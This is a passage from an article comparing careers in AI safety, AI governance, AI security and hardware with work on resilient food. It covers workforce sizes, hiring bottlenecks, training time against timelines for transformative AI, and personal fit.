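| Technical AI safety | About 600 in 2025 | Mathematics and machine-learning engineering |
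| AI governance and other non-technical work | About 500 in 2025 | Policy knowledge, contacts and often the right citizenship |
| Information security for AI | 40–60, focused on existential risk | Security experience, often from outside AI |
| AI hardware | 13–32 in mid-2023, focused on existential risk | Several years of engineering |
| Resilient food | ALLFED's $1.6 million would pay about 15 people | Engineering, agriculture, economics or emergency planning |

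The figures are full-time equivalents. The hardware and security counts may overlap with the rows above them, and the hardware count is old. In 2022, about 300 people worked on technical safety and about 100 on non-technical work, so governance has grown fastest since then.

### From dollars to careers

A donor and a job seeker could reasonably reach different answers. ALLFED has ideas and trained staff but has lost funding, so a new employee might take a salary that would have gone to a colleague. A donor who funds that salary adds a person to the field. AI safety has more trouble finding people than money. In two recent surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, organisations said senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill, and one expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers. One nonprofit wants to grow from about 40 to 80 people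 within a year. Somebody who can run such an organisation well may do far more by working there than by donating their salary.

Management is not on Grilo's list. It is among the easiest skills to move between fields, because people who have run hiring rounds and budgets for a food charity can do so for an AI institute. But 80,000 Hours warns that employers often reject experienced managers who know little about AI safety, so these managers would have to learn the subject first. It suggests treating the move as an "impact sabbatical", a few years at lower pay before returning to the private sector.

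Hardware is at the other extreme. The most useful expertise takes years of study or work, and chip companies typically expect a degree in computer engineering. 80,000 Hours says hardware experts are strongly needed now, but is less sure that they will be in five years or that the field needs many more of them. It recommends the path most clearly to people who already have the skills, and is unsure whether hardware is the best choice for people with no relevant experience.

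A career choice should take into account the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI. In the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that it arrives in three years, a 30% chance of ten and a 20% chance of forty. Someone already trained can expect 12.5 useful years on average. Someone who needs six years of training can expect eight, but has a 50% chance of getting none, and almost seven of those eight years come from the forty-year case. Long training therefore makes sense mainly for people who think AI progress has a good chance of slowing down. Food engineers who start with no training face the same problem.

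Career training can also do harm. A hardware student will probably get the best experience at a company like Nvidia, where good work may make chips cheaper and speed up AI. The high salaries also make it hard to leave for a think tank. 80,000 Hours suggests saving more than usual during those years, or donating everything above a fixed income.

Government work needs less technical training, but most federal jobs require American citizenship and living in Washington or travelling there regularly, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. The hours are long, job security is low, and many posts depend on which party holds power. 80,000 Hours also considers the risk of accidental harm higher than in most other governance careers, and warns that it can be hard to tell whether a policy you helped to pass was beneficial. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that people in government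 and think tanks will probably need a long time to have an effect, which is a serious drawback if transformative AI is only a few years away.

Security specialists have more flexibility. Karnofsky expects most of them to begin in junior jobs outside AI, and almost every large company needs their skills. An older list from 80,000 Hours suggests starting with "capture the flag" contests, in which participants practise breaking into and defending computers. That list left security and hardware out of its priority career paths because 80,000 Hours had not studied them much, but 80,000 Hours now includes both among its main AI careers. Advice can change this much during a single degree, so skills that employers want in several fields are safer than skills with only one use.

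Personal fit could matter more than the difference between the fields. If the average worker does twice as much good in food work as in AI work, anyone who would be more than twice as productive in AI work would still do more good there. For a gifted machine-learning engineer or a food scientist with ten years in fermentation, the difference in productivity between the fields is probably much more than twofold. Karnofsky thinks it is better to stay out of AI jobs for a while and build skills than to rush into one that suits you poorly. People who are unsure could spend a few weekends on a small project in each field, such as repeating a published safety experiment or estimating the cost of converting a local factory, and ask someone who hires in that field to judge the result.
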